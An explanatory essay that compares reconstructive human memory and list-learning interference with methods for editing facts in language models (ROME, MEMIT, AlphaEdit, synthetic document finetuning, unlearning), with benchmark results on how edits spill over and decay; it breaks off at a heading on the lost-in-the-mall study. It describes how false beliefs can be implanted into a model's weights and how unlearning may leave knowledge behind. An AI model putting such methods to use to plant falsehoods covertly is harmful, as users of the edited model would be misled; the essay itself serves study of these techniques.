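# What reconstructive human memory suggests about the side effects of editing a model's knowledge

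## How people rebuild memories and how a model's knowledge is changed

Reconstructive memory is the view that people remember by building an account from partial traces, general knowledge and whatever prompted the recollection, rather than by replaying a stored record. Psychologists have worked with this idea for about a century, and it helps explain why memories change over time, merge and sometimes describe events that never happened. In knowledge editing, a much newer practice, engineers change a particular fact that a trained language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, states without training it again from the start. They may want to update outdated information or add specialised facts, and related methods remove private or dangerous material.

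Editing a model's knowledge has side effects, and so does trying to alter what a person remembers. Memory research could help engineers work out where to look for damage if the two are similar enough, but it could also lead them to look in the wrong places.

### Encoding, traces and cues

Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Human Memory to AI Memory*, define encoding as turning information into a form that the brain can store, and recall as bringing stored information back into awareness. Between encoding and recall, the memory is held in a memory trace, or engram, which is the lasting physical change that an experience leaves in the brain. Guskjolen and Cembrowski (2023), in *Engram neurons*, review how traces form, drawing mostly on rodent studies. Neurons that are more excitable during learning tend to become part of the trace, and the connections among them then strengthen. During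 sleep and quiet rest, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that handles new memories of events, replays recent patterns of activity at twenty or more times their original speed. When experimenters disrupt this replay, the memory fails to consolidate. A memory that does consolidate comes to depend more on the cortex over the following weeks, and the version the cortex supports is vaguer than the original.

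A memory trace stays inactive until a cue activates it. A cue, such as a question, a smell or a street corner, works only to the extent that its information is also in the trace, a rule that *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall* credits to the psychologist Endel Tulving and colleagues. Someone who met a neighbour at the swimming pool may forget the neighbour's name at the supermarket and remember it at the pool. Computer models of recall also depend on cues. In *An embedded computational framework of memory*, a cue activates every trace that resembles it at the same time, with the closest matches activated most strongly, and the program derives its answer from the activated traces.

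### Bartlett's retelling studies

The best-known evidence for reconstruction comes from Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist who began his experiments in 1913 and published them in *Remembering* in 1932. As Wagoner (2015) describes in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, Bartlett gave students, colleagues and other Cambridge residents a Native American folk tale, "War of the Ghosts". In the tale, two young men go to a river to hunt seals and meet a canoe of warriors. One joins the war party and realises during the fighting that his companions are ghosts. They tell him he is wounded, though he feels nothing. He goes home and tells his story. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

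Bartlett picked the tale because its gaps and strange logic would trouble British readers. Each participant read it twice, wrote it down from memory about fifteen minutes later, and then wrote it down again at longer and longer intervals, in one case after ten years.

The retellings grew shorter and more English. "Hunting seals" became "fishing" and canoes became boats. The place names changed and then disappeared. Some readers turned the black thing into the dying man's breath, and at least one made it his soul. Another reader couldn't make sense of the ghosts and decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, which "made the whole thing more comprehensible". The largest changes came in the first version each reader wrote, and that version set the pattern for the later ones. Sometimes a reader's guess about a puzzling detail appeared only in comments on the first attempt, then replaced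 the detail in a later one.

Bartlett based his explanation on the schema, his word for the organised past experience that a person brings to anything new. He argued that readers kept a general impression and a few striking details, then built the rest to fit. He called remembering "an imaginative reconstruction, or construction".

Bartlett did not use modern statistics, and several later attempts to repeat his result failed. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, then followed his procedure closely, testing subjects after fifteen minutes, a week and six months. The subjects forgot much of the story, and the distorted share of what they did recall rose with the delay. Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, played a recording of the same story to undergraduates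 and found that sleep and retrieval practice each made recall stronger but also distorted it. Retelling a story is therefore one of the things that changes the memory of it.

"Reconstructive" describes how recall works, and a reconstructed memory can still be accurate. Textbooks often present the finding as if it made memory generally worthless, but Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett overstated his own results. One of his subjects recalled two of the story's proper names ten years after her first test. His theory also allows for plenty of accurate recall, since material that already fits a person's schemas needs no reshaping.

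### Where a memory came from, and how much of it remains

When people remember something, they also judge where it came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) states the central premise that a memory carries no label naming its origin, so people infer the origin from what the memory is like. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that it came from the radio rather than television. These inferences can be wrong. Garrison's team showed or played familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy" to 45 adults, sometimes leaving out the second word for them to supply. When participants later confused the two cases, they more often remembered a word they had supplied as one they had been given than the reverse. People can mistake an interviewer's suggestion for their own memory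 in the same way.

According to fuzzy-trace theory, an experience leaves one memory trace of its details and another of its meaning, or gist, and the detailed trace fades faster. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2023) summarise the theory in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*. *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion* gives the example of having a Coke at lunch. A person left with only the gist remembers a cold, fizzy drink and may sincerely report a Sprite.

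### How a language model holds a fact

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text using a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a procedure called gradient descent compares each prediction with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this across an enormous body of writing. A model completes "The Danube flows into the" with "Black Sea" because its weights give "Black Sea" a high probability after those words, not because someone entered the fact into a table.

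*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes how a transformer, the standard design for these models, produces such a completion. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. In the early layers, components called attention combine the words of the name into one list of numbers, stored at the name's last word. Feed-forward components in the next layers take that list as input and add properties associated with the name. Attention in later layers then selects the property needed to complete the sentence. The feed-forward components work rather like a memory that returns an association when given a cue.

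Researchers do not fully agree that feed-forward layers hold a model's facts. In *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey of memory in AI systems, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) present this hypothesis alongside a rival one that gives attention the larger role. They also cover work that traces facts to circuits running through both. On any of these accounts, no fact is stored separately from the others. One analysis in the survey proposes that several unrelated facts can share the same internal key. Another estimates that a fully trained transformer can hold about two bits of knowledge per weight, so its capacity is limited and facts have to share it.

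### Four ways to change the answer

Suppose someone wants a model to answer that the Danube flows into the Adriatic, although it flows into the Black Sea.

The simplest way to give a model new information is to state it in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers: "For this exercise, the Danube flows into the Adriatic." This doesn't change the weights, so in a new conversation the model will again say that the Danube flows into the Black Sea. Many commercial systems do this automatically, using software that finds relevant documents and inserts them before the user's question. Wu and colleagues therefore distinguish parametric memory, which is stored in the weights, from memory in outside documents.

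Locate-then-edit methods change a model's weights directly. One of them, MEMIT, built by Meng's team, can insert thousands of facts at once. To find where to edit, the researchers switch off parts of the network and measure how much each internal state contributes to recalling known facts. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, this test picked out layers 3 to 8. Next they search for a list of numbers that, placed at the last word of "the Danube", would make "Adriatic" the likely completion. They try it after various random openings so that it does not depend on one context. They then change the feed-forward weights layer by layer, so that each of the six layers contributes about an equal share of the change. A formula sets the size of each layer's change by balancing the new association against an estimate of what the layer already holds.

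In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the training process determines which weights change. A language model writes many documents that assume the Adriatic claim is true, such as encyclopedia entries, shipping guides, school worksheets, and news reports about floods at the river's mouth. Engineers then continue training the target model on them. Because the documents can mention the claim's consequences, they train the model to use the falsehood as well as state it. In the scheme of Jia and colleagues, SDF would count as incremental training, their term for adding knowledge by training an existing model further.

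Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model. An engineer might want a model that can no longer say where the Danube ends but still answers normally about the Rhine. One common method runs training backwards on the material to forget, which makes the right answer less likely, and trains normally on other material to preserve the rest. The same method could remove the Adriatic claim after someone has implanted it, and then it matters a good deal whether the model answers "the Black Sea" again. Jia and colleagues formally define the goal as making the new model's outputs differ as much as possible from the old model's on the material to forget, and as little as possible on the material to keep. Because this definition covers only outputs, a model could meet it with the information still in its weights.

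### The usual scores

Meng and colleagues judge an edit mainly on efficacy, generalization and specificity. Efficacy measures whether the model is more likely to give the new answer than the old one to the edited question, "Which sea does the Danube flow into?" Generalization measures whether it still answers "the Adriatic" when the question is reworded, for example as "On the coast of which sea is the mouth of the Danube?" Specificity measures whether the edit leaves other subjects unchanged, so the model should still say, correctly, that the Dnieper flows into the Black Sea. They also check fluency, because a clumsy edit can leave a model repeating "Adriatic Adriatic Adriatic".

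When Meng's team used MEMIT to insert 10,000 real facts into GPT-J, the edited model scored 96.7 per cent on efficacy, 89.7 on reworded questions and 26.6 on specificity. The unedited model had scored only 27.0 on the same specificity questions because it had never known most of the answers. Those questions concerned unrelated facts drawn at random, so a good score is little evidence that editing a fact leaves closely related facts intact.

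Some questions fall outside all three scores. "Which country contains the Danube delta?" does not reword the edited question, yet its answer ought to change, because a river that ends in the Adriatic cannot have its delta in Romania. Jia and colleagues describe newer benchmarks that add questions whose answers follow from the edit by a further step.

### What the memory research leads one to expect

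The findings on human memory suggest five expectations for language models. The works cited for them here mostly describe people, so applying them to an edited model is an extrapolation.

1. Old answers survive. People who stop reporting something have not necessarily lost it. In the research with children that Otgaar and colleagues review, erasure did not explain why the children left out things they had done. A model that now answers "Adriatic" may likewise still produce "Black Sea" when the question comes from another angle.

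2. Changes spread to neighbours. Practising the pair "fruit–apple" makes "pear" harder to recall, another effect in the same review. An edit to the Danube might disturb the Dnieper, or Vienna.

3. Plausible falsehoods take hold best. According to *False memories in forensic psychology*, people adopt a suggested detail more readily when it fits what they already know, and they reject one that they cannot work into the rest of their recollection. The Adriatic should then be easier to implant than the Pacific.

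4. Corrections leave a residue. Some people keep vivid recollections of an event after they have stopped believing that it took place. If engineers implant the Adriatic and later correct it, some of its influence may remain.

5. Removed knowledge is quickly relearned. Wu and colleagues note that people often relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, because remnants of the trace persist. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this in the 1880s by counting how many fewer exposures a list of nonsense syllables needed the second time. Psychologists call the difference savings. An unlearned model that recovers the Black Sea after very little retraining would show something similar.

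### Grounds for the comparison, and against it

The best argument for taking these expectations seriously rests on two properties that language models share with human memory, at least roughly. It doesn't require models to resemble brains in general. The first property is that storage overlaps, so a change made for one item partly affects others. Jia and colleagues cite work on small transformers in which, once the data exceed the model's capacity, two different associations can be stored in the same place and interfere. This overlap is a reason to expect an edit to damage other knowledge. The second property is that recall depends on a cue, so an item that fails to appear under one cue can appear under another. Meng and colleagues point out that a model's answers vary with the phrasing of the question. This dependence on cues is a reason to expect old answers to survive an edit. Neither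 property does much to support the expectation about plausibility, which in people seems to involve judging whether a suggestion could be true.

Some researchers have published closer parallels. Jia and colleagues liken a model's weights to the neocortex, the brain's slow store of general knowledge, and outside documents to the hippocampus. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026) turns a similar idea into a working simulation. Its artificial hippocampus stores the gist of each event plus any surprising details. A language model serves as the neocortex and rebuilds the event from that summary. The prompt represents working memory, which is what a person holds in mind at a given moment. Replay during rest then trains the language model on the rebuilt events. The model's recollections drift towards what it already predicted,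 much as the recollections of Bartlett's readers drifted towards boats and fishing.

Spens and Burgess's simulation is a respectable precedent, though they built it to explain human memory, not to predict what an edit does. It also poses a problem for anyone who wants to borrow from Bartlett. In their scheme, the weights correspond to general knowledge, so editing them is closer to changing what someone knows about European rivers than to changing that person's memory of a boat trip. Much of the human research concerns memories of particular events, like the boat trip.

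Models have no lived episodes to remember, which is probably the most serious objection to the comparison. Otgaar and colleagues distinguish believing that an event happened from recollecting it. People believe that they were born, for example, but have no recollection of it. Everything in a model's weights about the Danube is likewise held without recollection. A human finding that depends on how vivid a memory feels, or on whether it has sound but no pictures, therefore has no obvious counterpart in a model.

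A person's new memory keeps changing for weeks as the brain replays it, including during sleep, whereas an edit to a model is finished when the engineer stops, unless someone deliberately mixes old material into further training. Models also learn by gradient descent, which adjusts weights to reduce a measured error on chosen examples, and it is an open question whether brains learn in a similar way. The same outcome, such as fast relearning, could therefore have different causes in a person and in a model. The difference is greater for locate-then-edit, which makes a calculated change to a few chosen layers, unlike anything in ordinary human learning.

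The last difference is that questioning a person alters the memory under study, as Bartlett's first retellings did, while a model's weights do not change when it answers. Nobody can go back and question the same person without the misleading suggestion, but researchers can keep the unedited model as a control and put every question to a fresh copy. This makes the effects of an edit far easier to isolate than those of a suggestion. The difference also means human results that depend on repeated interviewing may not carry over to models at all, except perhaps within a single long conversation, where earlier answers stay in the prompt and can shape later ones.

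## How new learning disrupts old in theory, in list learning and under repeated edits

Changing one fact in a language model can disturb others because the facts share weights. In an idealised memory, simple algebra gives the size of the disturbance. Psychologists have measured a related effect in people, called retroactive interference, in which later learning makes earlier learning harder to recall. Small networks and repeatedly edited language models often lose old material much more abruptly than people do.

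### A memory in a single matrix

A linear associative memory is a matrix, or grid of numbers, that turns one list of numbers into another. The input list, or key, represents a cue such as "the Danube", and the output list, or value, represents what goes with that cue. If W is the matrix, k the key and v the value, then v = Wk. The same matrix stores every association. Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson each described such memories in 1972. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to language models by treating the last matrix in a feed-forward component as W.

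To edit one fact, an engineer needs a new matrix W′ that turns k into a chosen value v*. The old matrix gives Wk, so the change has to supply the difference, r = v* − Wk. Write the change as ruᵀ, where u is a list of numbers that determines how strongly the change responds to each key. (The raised T lays a list on its side, and uᵀk means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.) The response to k must be exactly one, so uᵀk = 1. Any part of u at right angles to k makes the change bigger without helping to meet that condition. The smallest possible u therefore points along k, which gives u = k/(kᵀk) and

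W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying by k confirms the result, because kᵀk cancels and leaves Wk + v* − Wk, which is v*.

The same formula gives the edit's side effect on any other key m, which now produces its old value plus r times (kᵀm)/(kᵀk). When both keys have length one, that fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. The value for a key whose cosine with k is 0.6 therefore changes by 0.6r, and a key at right angles to k keeps its old value.

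Suppose a toy memory has entries for three rivers, and each river's value lists its scores for the Black Sea, the Adriatic and the North Sea, in that order. An engineer edits only the Danube's entry.

| River | Key | Cosine with the Danube | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Dnieper | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.6, 0) |
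| Rhine | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The Dnieper's highest score is now for the Adriatic, although nobody edited it. The Rhine still flows into the North Sea.

Overlap between keys is also useful because it lets an edit apply to reworded questions. A reworded question about the Danube produces a slightly different key, which retrieves the new answer only because it overlaps strongly with the edited key. If keys didn't overlap at all, every wording would need a separate edit.

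### How ROME and AlphaEdit protect other facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, the method from which MEMIT grew. ROME edits one fact in one layer. To find the key, the researchers run the subject's name through the model after each of about 50 short random openings and average the resulting lists of numbers. They find the value by a search like MEMIT's, with an added penalty to keep the model's idea of the subject the same. In an edit about the Danube, the penalty applies to any change in how the model continues "The Danube is a", so that the model still treats the Danube as a river.

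The update then takes account of other keys:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C summarises which directions keys usually point in, and the researchers estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text. Of all the matrices that store the new fact exactly, the formula gives the one with the least total squared error on the existing associations. If C treated all directions alike, the formula would reduce to the plain one. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) gives the plain formula as ROME's update, and so leaves out ROME's main protection for other facts.

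C⁻¹ makes ROME's edit rely less on directions that many keys share and more on rare ones. Suppose the Danube and the Dnieper again have a cosine of 0.6, but overlap only in one component common to river names. If that component is six times as strong in the sample as each component that distinguishes the two rivers, and the components are uncorrelated, the Dnieper moves by only 0.2 of the edit. If the shared component is half as strong as the others, the Dnieper moves by 0.75 of the edit, which is more than under the plain formula.

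This works well for single edits. Meng, Bau and colleagues inserted false facts into GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, and tested whether it still answered correctly about similar subjects. It did in 75.4 per cent of tests, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. When they instead used ordinary training on the new fact in one layer, the figure fell to 40.4 per cent.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects old facts more strictly. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds the directions in which those keys have almost no strength, known as the null space. It then projects the edit onto these directions. If P is the projection and Δ the change to W, the method adds ΔP instead of Δ, and ΔP multiplied by any preserved key gives zero. A further term in the formula penalises new edits for disturbing earlier ones but does not rule this out.

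In the toy memory, protecting the Dnieper means using only the part of the Danube's key at right angles to the Dnieper's. The edit can still succeed, but the change to the matrix must be 1.25 times as large. The output for an unprotected key at (0, 1, 0), which the plain edit would not have changed, now moves by 0.75 of the edit in the opposite direction. If the cosine between the two rivers' keys were 0.99, the change would have to be about seven times as large. Fang and colleagues also penalise large changes, so their method would tend to write the new fact only partly here. If the protected keys covered every direction, the method could not write the fact at all.

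The sample of preserved facts also limits AlphaEdit. Fang and colleagues prove that the edit does not affect preserved keys, but no sample can contain everything a model knows, and in practice they count a direction as unused when its strength is very low rather than zero. After 2,000 false facts in Llama 3, an open model with eight billion weights, AlphaEdit had installed 98.9 per cent of the new answers and MEMIT 65.7 per cent. Correct answers about similar subjects fell from 89.5 per cent of tests before editing to 67.9 per cent with AlphaEdit and 51.6 per cent with MEMIT.

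### How spillover adds up

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect of applying ROME's formula repeatedly. Each edit moves every other fact by the size of the edit multiplied by the overlap between the two keys, after allowing for C. These disturbances add up over all the edits for an original fact, and over all later edits for an edited fact. The oldest edits should therefore be disturbed most.

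The total would be zero if all the keys were at right angles. But if each key is a list of d numbers, no more than d keys can be at right angles to one another, and a model has to store far more facts than that. Networks fit in more keys by using directions that are nearly at right angles, which is called superposition. Hu and colleagues measured the overlap between 128 facts in eleven models and found some in every layer. Most pairs of facts had almost none, but a few had a great deal. Larger models in the same family generally had less overlap.

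Small overlaps could matter after enough edits. If a typical overlap were 0.02 and its sign varied at random, about 2,500 edits of similar size would shift an average fact by roughly the size of one edit. If all the shifts were in the same direction, the total would be fifty times as large. Hu and colleagues argue that interference grows in proportion to the number of edits. Random signs would make it grow much more slowly, so the outcome depends on whether the edited facts resemble one another.

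Hu and colleagues' most striking pair is the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Their overlap in the first layer of GPT-J is 1.00, so an edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. The next example is "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". The names in each pair end in much the same characters, and by the first layer the model has done little to combine the parts of a name, so the overlap may reflect spelling more than knowledge. MEMIT edits GPT-J in later layers, where Hu and colleagues found other pairs of facts that overlap.

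### People who learn two lists

In 1959 the psychologists Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood studied interference between associations by having people learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax–regal". The same people then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, perhaps "dax–sleek". Psychologists call this design A–B, A–C because the cue A stays the same while the response changes from B to C. At the end, the experimenters asked for both adjectives.

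*APECS*, which describes a later computer model of the task, reports that people practised the second list until they got more than 90 per cent of it right, and then recalled about 50 per cent of the first. Control groups indicated that the passage of time alone did not explain the drop. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) adds that recall of the first list fell fairly gradually as people practised the second.

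Asking for both adjectives helps separate competition from unlearning, two explanations that Delprato distinguishes in a later study of list learning. In competition, "regal" is still available, but "sleek" comes to mind first or the person confuses the lists. In unlearning, the link from "dax" to "regal" has weakened. Letting people give both responses in their own time keeps competition low, so psychologists have treated the remaining loss as a measure of unlearning. Even then, people may relearn the old pair faster than they would learn a new one, which suggests that some trace of it survives.

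The linear memory has no equivalent of that test, because each key gives only one value. McCloskey and Cohen, whose network appears below, dealt with this by adding the list to the input, so that "dax in list one" and "dax in list two" are different but overlapping cues. If the syllable and the list contribute equally to the key, the two cues have a cosine of 0.5, and the plain formula moves the first answer by half an edit. The match with the human figure is a coincidence, because the human figure is a fraction of the words on a list, while this one is a fraction of the length of an edit.

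Editing a model to say that the Danube flows into the Adriatic (C) instead of the Black Sea (B) is also an A–B, A–C task. Barnes and Underwood counted the loss of B as damage, but an engineer wants B to disappear and worries instead about damage to the answers for other cues, such as the Dnieper. Barnes and Underwood's result is therefore better evidence about whether old answers survive a change than about whether the change spreads.

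In *CoME*, Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025) argue that the brain weakens outdated memories to stop them interfering with new ones, and they designed an editing method to do the same. It estimates the change that would write the old answer into the model, sets aside whatever that change shares with the one that writes the new answer, and subtracts the rest during the edit. After 10,000 edits to real facts in GPT-J, adding this step to MEMIT raised accuracy on reworded questions by 3.3 points, to 93.0 per cent. In Llama 3, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 63.2 to 62.5 per cent. If conflict with old answers were the main problem, removing them should have helped both models.

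### A network that lost its sums

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested whether a small neural network would forget as people do. As French recounts, they first trained it on 17 addition facts involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right. They then trained it on 17 facts involving two. Within five rounds, accuracy on the first set had fallen to 20 per cent. After five more it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the first set right.

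McCloskey and Cohen then ran a closer imitation of Barnes and Underwood's experiment, and again the network lost the old associations abruptly. Roger Ratcliff found the same problem in networks of several sizes and types. Researchers call this abrupt loss catastrophic interference, to distinguish it from the milder interference in people.

French traces the problem largely to overlapping representations, as the matrix algebra would suggest. Training on the twos adjusts weights that the ones also depend on, and nothing in the new examples corrects the damage. Many early remedies made the representations overlap less, for instance by activating only a few units for each input. They reduced forgetting, but networks with such sparse representations were also worse at handling new examples.

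French also reviews a finding that is more encouraging for language models. When Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington first trained a network on random samples from a highly structured subject, its later learning no longer caused catastrophic interference. The network had picked up the subject's regularities, so new examples resembled old ones and caused little disruption. A language model starts with far more of this preparation than McCloskey and Cohen's network did. But the preparation may help little when an edit contradicts what the model has learned, as moving the Danube does.

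The contrast between gradual human forgetting and catastrophic network forgetting also has exceptions. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports that people learning movements showed signs of catastrophic interference under some conditions and seemed immune to it under others. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after eight, then after 40 again. Having learned the 40-second interval before did not seem to help them relearn it. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly. The order of training may therefore matter as much as whether the learner is an animal or a network.

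### Fast storage and slow learning

People do not usually lose their knowledge of addition when they learn something new. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why there are complementary learning systems in the hippocampus and neocortex*, propose that this is because the brain divides learning between two systems. The hippocampus stores a new experience quickly, and each replay of it changes the connections in the neocortex only a little. Part of their evidence comes from patients in whom damage to the hippocampal system disrupted recent memories but left remote ones intact, as one would expect if older memories had already moved into the neocortex.

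A repeat of a simulation by David Rumelhart illustrates why the neocortex should learn slowly. A network learned simple statements about living things, such as that a robin can grow, move and fly. It saw all the statements in every round of training and changed its weights slightly after each one, a method called interleaved learning. After 200 rounds its internal representations separated plants from animals. After 500 they also grouped birds with birds and trees with trees, although these groupings were not training targets. Such groupings help a learner to generalise. They also make rapid changes dangerous, because the representations overlap and a large change made for one bird will affect the others.

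The hippocampus reduces that danger by giving similar events distinct representations. According to O'Reilly and Norman's *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory*, its cells fire much more sparsely than those of the neocortex, and this sparse activity reduces overlap, an effect they call pattern separation. In the toy memory, pattern separation would make the keys for the Danube and the Dnieper more nearly perpendicular before anything new was stored.

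McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly wrote about brains and small networks. If their account carries over to language models, a sudden change to a model's shared weights should damage related knowledge, and a series of such changes should damage it more. Mixing old material into the training should limit the damage, as should storing new facts outside the weights, where a program can look them up.

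The prediction fits training on new facts alone better than it fits ROME or MEMIT. Those methods change the weights suddenly, but their formulas include C, a summary of old keys. In a single linear layer, MEMIT's formula gives the weights that interleaved training on the old and new associations would eventually reach. This result is only as good as the sample behind C and the assumption that a layer behaves like one matrix. A sudden edit can therefore take old associations into account, but these approximations become less reliable as edits accumulate.

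### A forgetting curve measured in edits

*ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how long an edit survives later edits. An edit's memory age is the number of edits made since, so a fact changed in edit 260 and tested after edit 300 has a memory age of 40. The forgetting curve gives the share of correct answers at each memory age. The half-life is the memory age at which the smoothed curve first falls to half its starting value.

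The team applied up to 500 edits in a row and tested all the earlier ones after every ten. In one part of the benchmark, each edit changed an isolated fact. For example, one edit changed the answer to "How old is Donald Rodriguez?" from 79 to 22. The other part used multiple-choice questions about a simulated social network. The team tried four editing methods on four open models with seven or eight billion weights.

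On isolated facts, MEMIT did very badly. It installed no new answers in either version of Llama, and in the other two models its half-lives were only five and six edits. Two further methods, WISE and UltraEdit, never got more than 12 per cent of new edits right. AlphaEdit did far better, but its results varied widely between models:

| Model edited with AlphaEdit | New edits correct | Earlier edits correct | Half-life in edits | Change when reworded |
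|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 56% | 27.5% | 39 | −5.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 73.3% | 236 | −16.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 88.5% | 452 | −55.9 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 100% | 97.9% | over 500 | −93.0 points |

The models that kept the edits longest were the worst at using them when the question was reworded. DeepSeek-R1 almost always kept the answer to "How old is Donald Rodriguez?" but almost never gave it when asked for Donald Rodriguez's age. People's recall also depends on cues, but a person who could answer one of these questions would rarely fail the other. AlphaEdit may store the answer in whatever is unusual about the original key, while protecting the ordinary part, so that a reworded question doesn't retrieve it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Fang and colleagues got 94.2 per cent on reworded questions after 2,000 edits to Llama 3.

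Ebbinghaus's curve for human memory falls smoothly over time. MEMIT's curve collapses almost at once, while AlphaEdit's on DeepSeek-R1 is nearly flat. On the social-network questions, some curves go up and down, and a few rise overall, as if the model retained older edits better than newer ones.

These rises may reflect how cleanly the oldest edits went in rather than any later strengthening. Only the first edits in a sequence can reach a great age, and the researchers made those when the model was least damaged. A long half-life also shows only that a score stayed near its starting point, however low that was. The multiple-choice questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25 per cent right at any age. WISE scored 25.8 per cent on earlier edits in Llama 3.1, so its half-life of 311 edits there is almost meaningless.

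Counting a model's later edits is more like counting how much people have practised a second list than like measuring forgetting over time, as Ebbinghaus did. A model that nobody edits or retrains loses no knowledge over time. By that comparison, Barnes and Underwood's participants, who kept about half of the first list, did much better than MEMIT and much worse than AlphaEdit on DeepSeek-R1.

### Longer sequences and real updates

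ForgetBench uses invented facts and stops at 500 edits because most of the combinations Gu and colleagues tried had broken down by then. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built a much larger test from real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. The test contains 506,035 question-answer pairs in eight batches covering February to July 2024. They tested five open models with seven or eight billion weights.

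ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred updates. WISE, which keeps its changes in a separate copy of some weights, avoided a collapse but drifted back to the model's original accuracy within 10,000 updates. Ordinary further training with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, did better than all three. It worked well for about 100,000 updates and then declined, in some tests to below the model's starting level. When only a quarter of each new batch's changes were blended into the added weights, the model learned more slowly at first but kept improving its coverage of new facts across the whole set. It also lost very little from earlier batches, and training on a new batch sometimes improved its answers about an old one.

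Keeping the new facts outside the model worked best. The researchers stored the questions and answers in a database, and a program added the two closest matches to the prompt. Accuracy was nearly perfect on the stored questions and 78.6 per cent on reworded ones, but answering took up to twice as long. Accuracy barely improved on questions that required combining two new facts, partly because the program found both facts only about a tenth of the time.

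These results fit the complementary learning systems account quite well, although Thede and colleagues do not test it. The separate store resembles fast learning in the hippocampus, and blending in a fraction of each change resembles slow learning in the neocortex. But as the separate store filled up, accuracy on reworded questions from older batches fell, because the program retrieved irrelevant entries more often. The old facts were still intact in the database, so the loss came from competition at retrieval, a kind of interference much like thinking of "sleek" when trying to remember "regal".

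That study did not include AlphaEdit, but Suresh and Hariharan have tested it over long sequences of edits. They reproduced its main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. By 5,000, all four models had fallen to between 48 and 49 per cent on the edited questions. The score is how often the model rates the new answer as more likely than the old one, so choosing at random would score about 50. Accuracy on similar subjects had also fallen to about half. The researchers suggest that the edits may have used up the available directions in the null space.

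Two of the models then recovered, GPT-J almost fully (97.8 per cent by 10,000 edits) and Llama 3 8B partly (69.4 per cent). The algebra does not explain why a damaged memory would recover as the edits continue, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is an error in the evaluation. They also found that edited models produced incoherent text as early as 2,000 edits, although this too may come from a fault in the published code. The decline in general ability is easier to interpret. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 8B fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

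### The limits of theory and simulation

In a single matrix, the smallest edit to what one key retrieves must also change what any overlapping key retrieves, and protecting every direction leaves no room for new facts. But a language model passes the result through many more layers, some of which can dampen or amplify the change. Researchers therefore have to test a real model to find out whether a cosine of 0.6 between two keys is enough to make it say that the Dnieper flows into the Adriatic.

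McCloskey and Cohen's simulations showed that shared weights and one-sided training are enough to cause sudden forgetting. They don't show that people forget gradually for a milder version of the same reason, since human recall also involves competition, replay and deliberate effort. Results from small networks may also not carry over to large ones. McRae and Hetherington's result might suggest that well-trained language models would absorb new facts safely, which holds for a fairly long time with LoRA but fails within a few hundred updates with ROME.

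Hu and colleagues call overlap the fundamental reason why repeated editing fails, a claim that goes further than their evidence. They derive the interference from the formula and show that real models contain overlap, but this does not rule out other causes of collapse, such as edited weights growing too large. A more direct test would be to make two series of edits of equal size to the same model, one to subjects with strongly overlapping keys and one to subjects with almost no overlap. If overlap is the main cause, the first series should break the model much sooner.

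## Experiments that implant false memories in people and false beliefs in models

A model that says the Danube flows into the Adriatic after an edit may have learned this as a fact about the river, or it may only have learned a new response to one question. Psychologists face a similar problem with people. Someone who agrees that they got lost in a shop as a child may remember it, believe it without remembering it, or just be going along with the interviewer. Researchers in both fields have tried to tell these cases apart by implanting something false and testing how fully the person or model adopts it.

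The human results on false beliefs are a better guide to what an edit might do than those on false memories, because a model has no episodes to recollect. People with a false belief are only convinced that something happened, while people with a false memory seem to remember it.

### The lost-in-the-mall study

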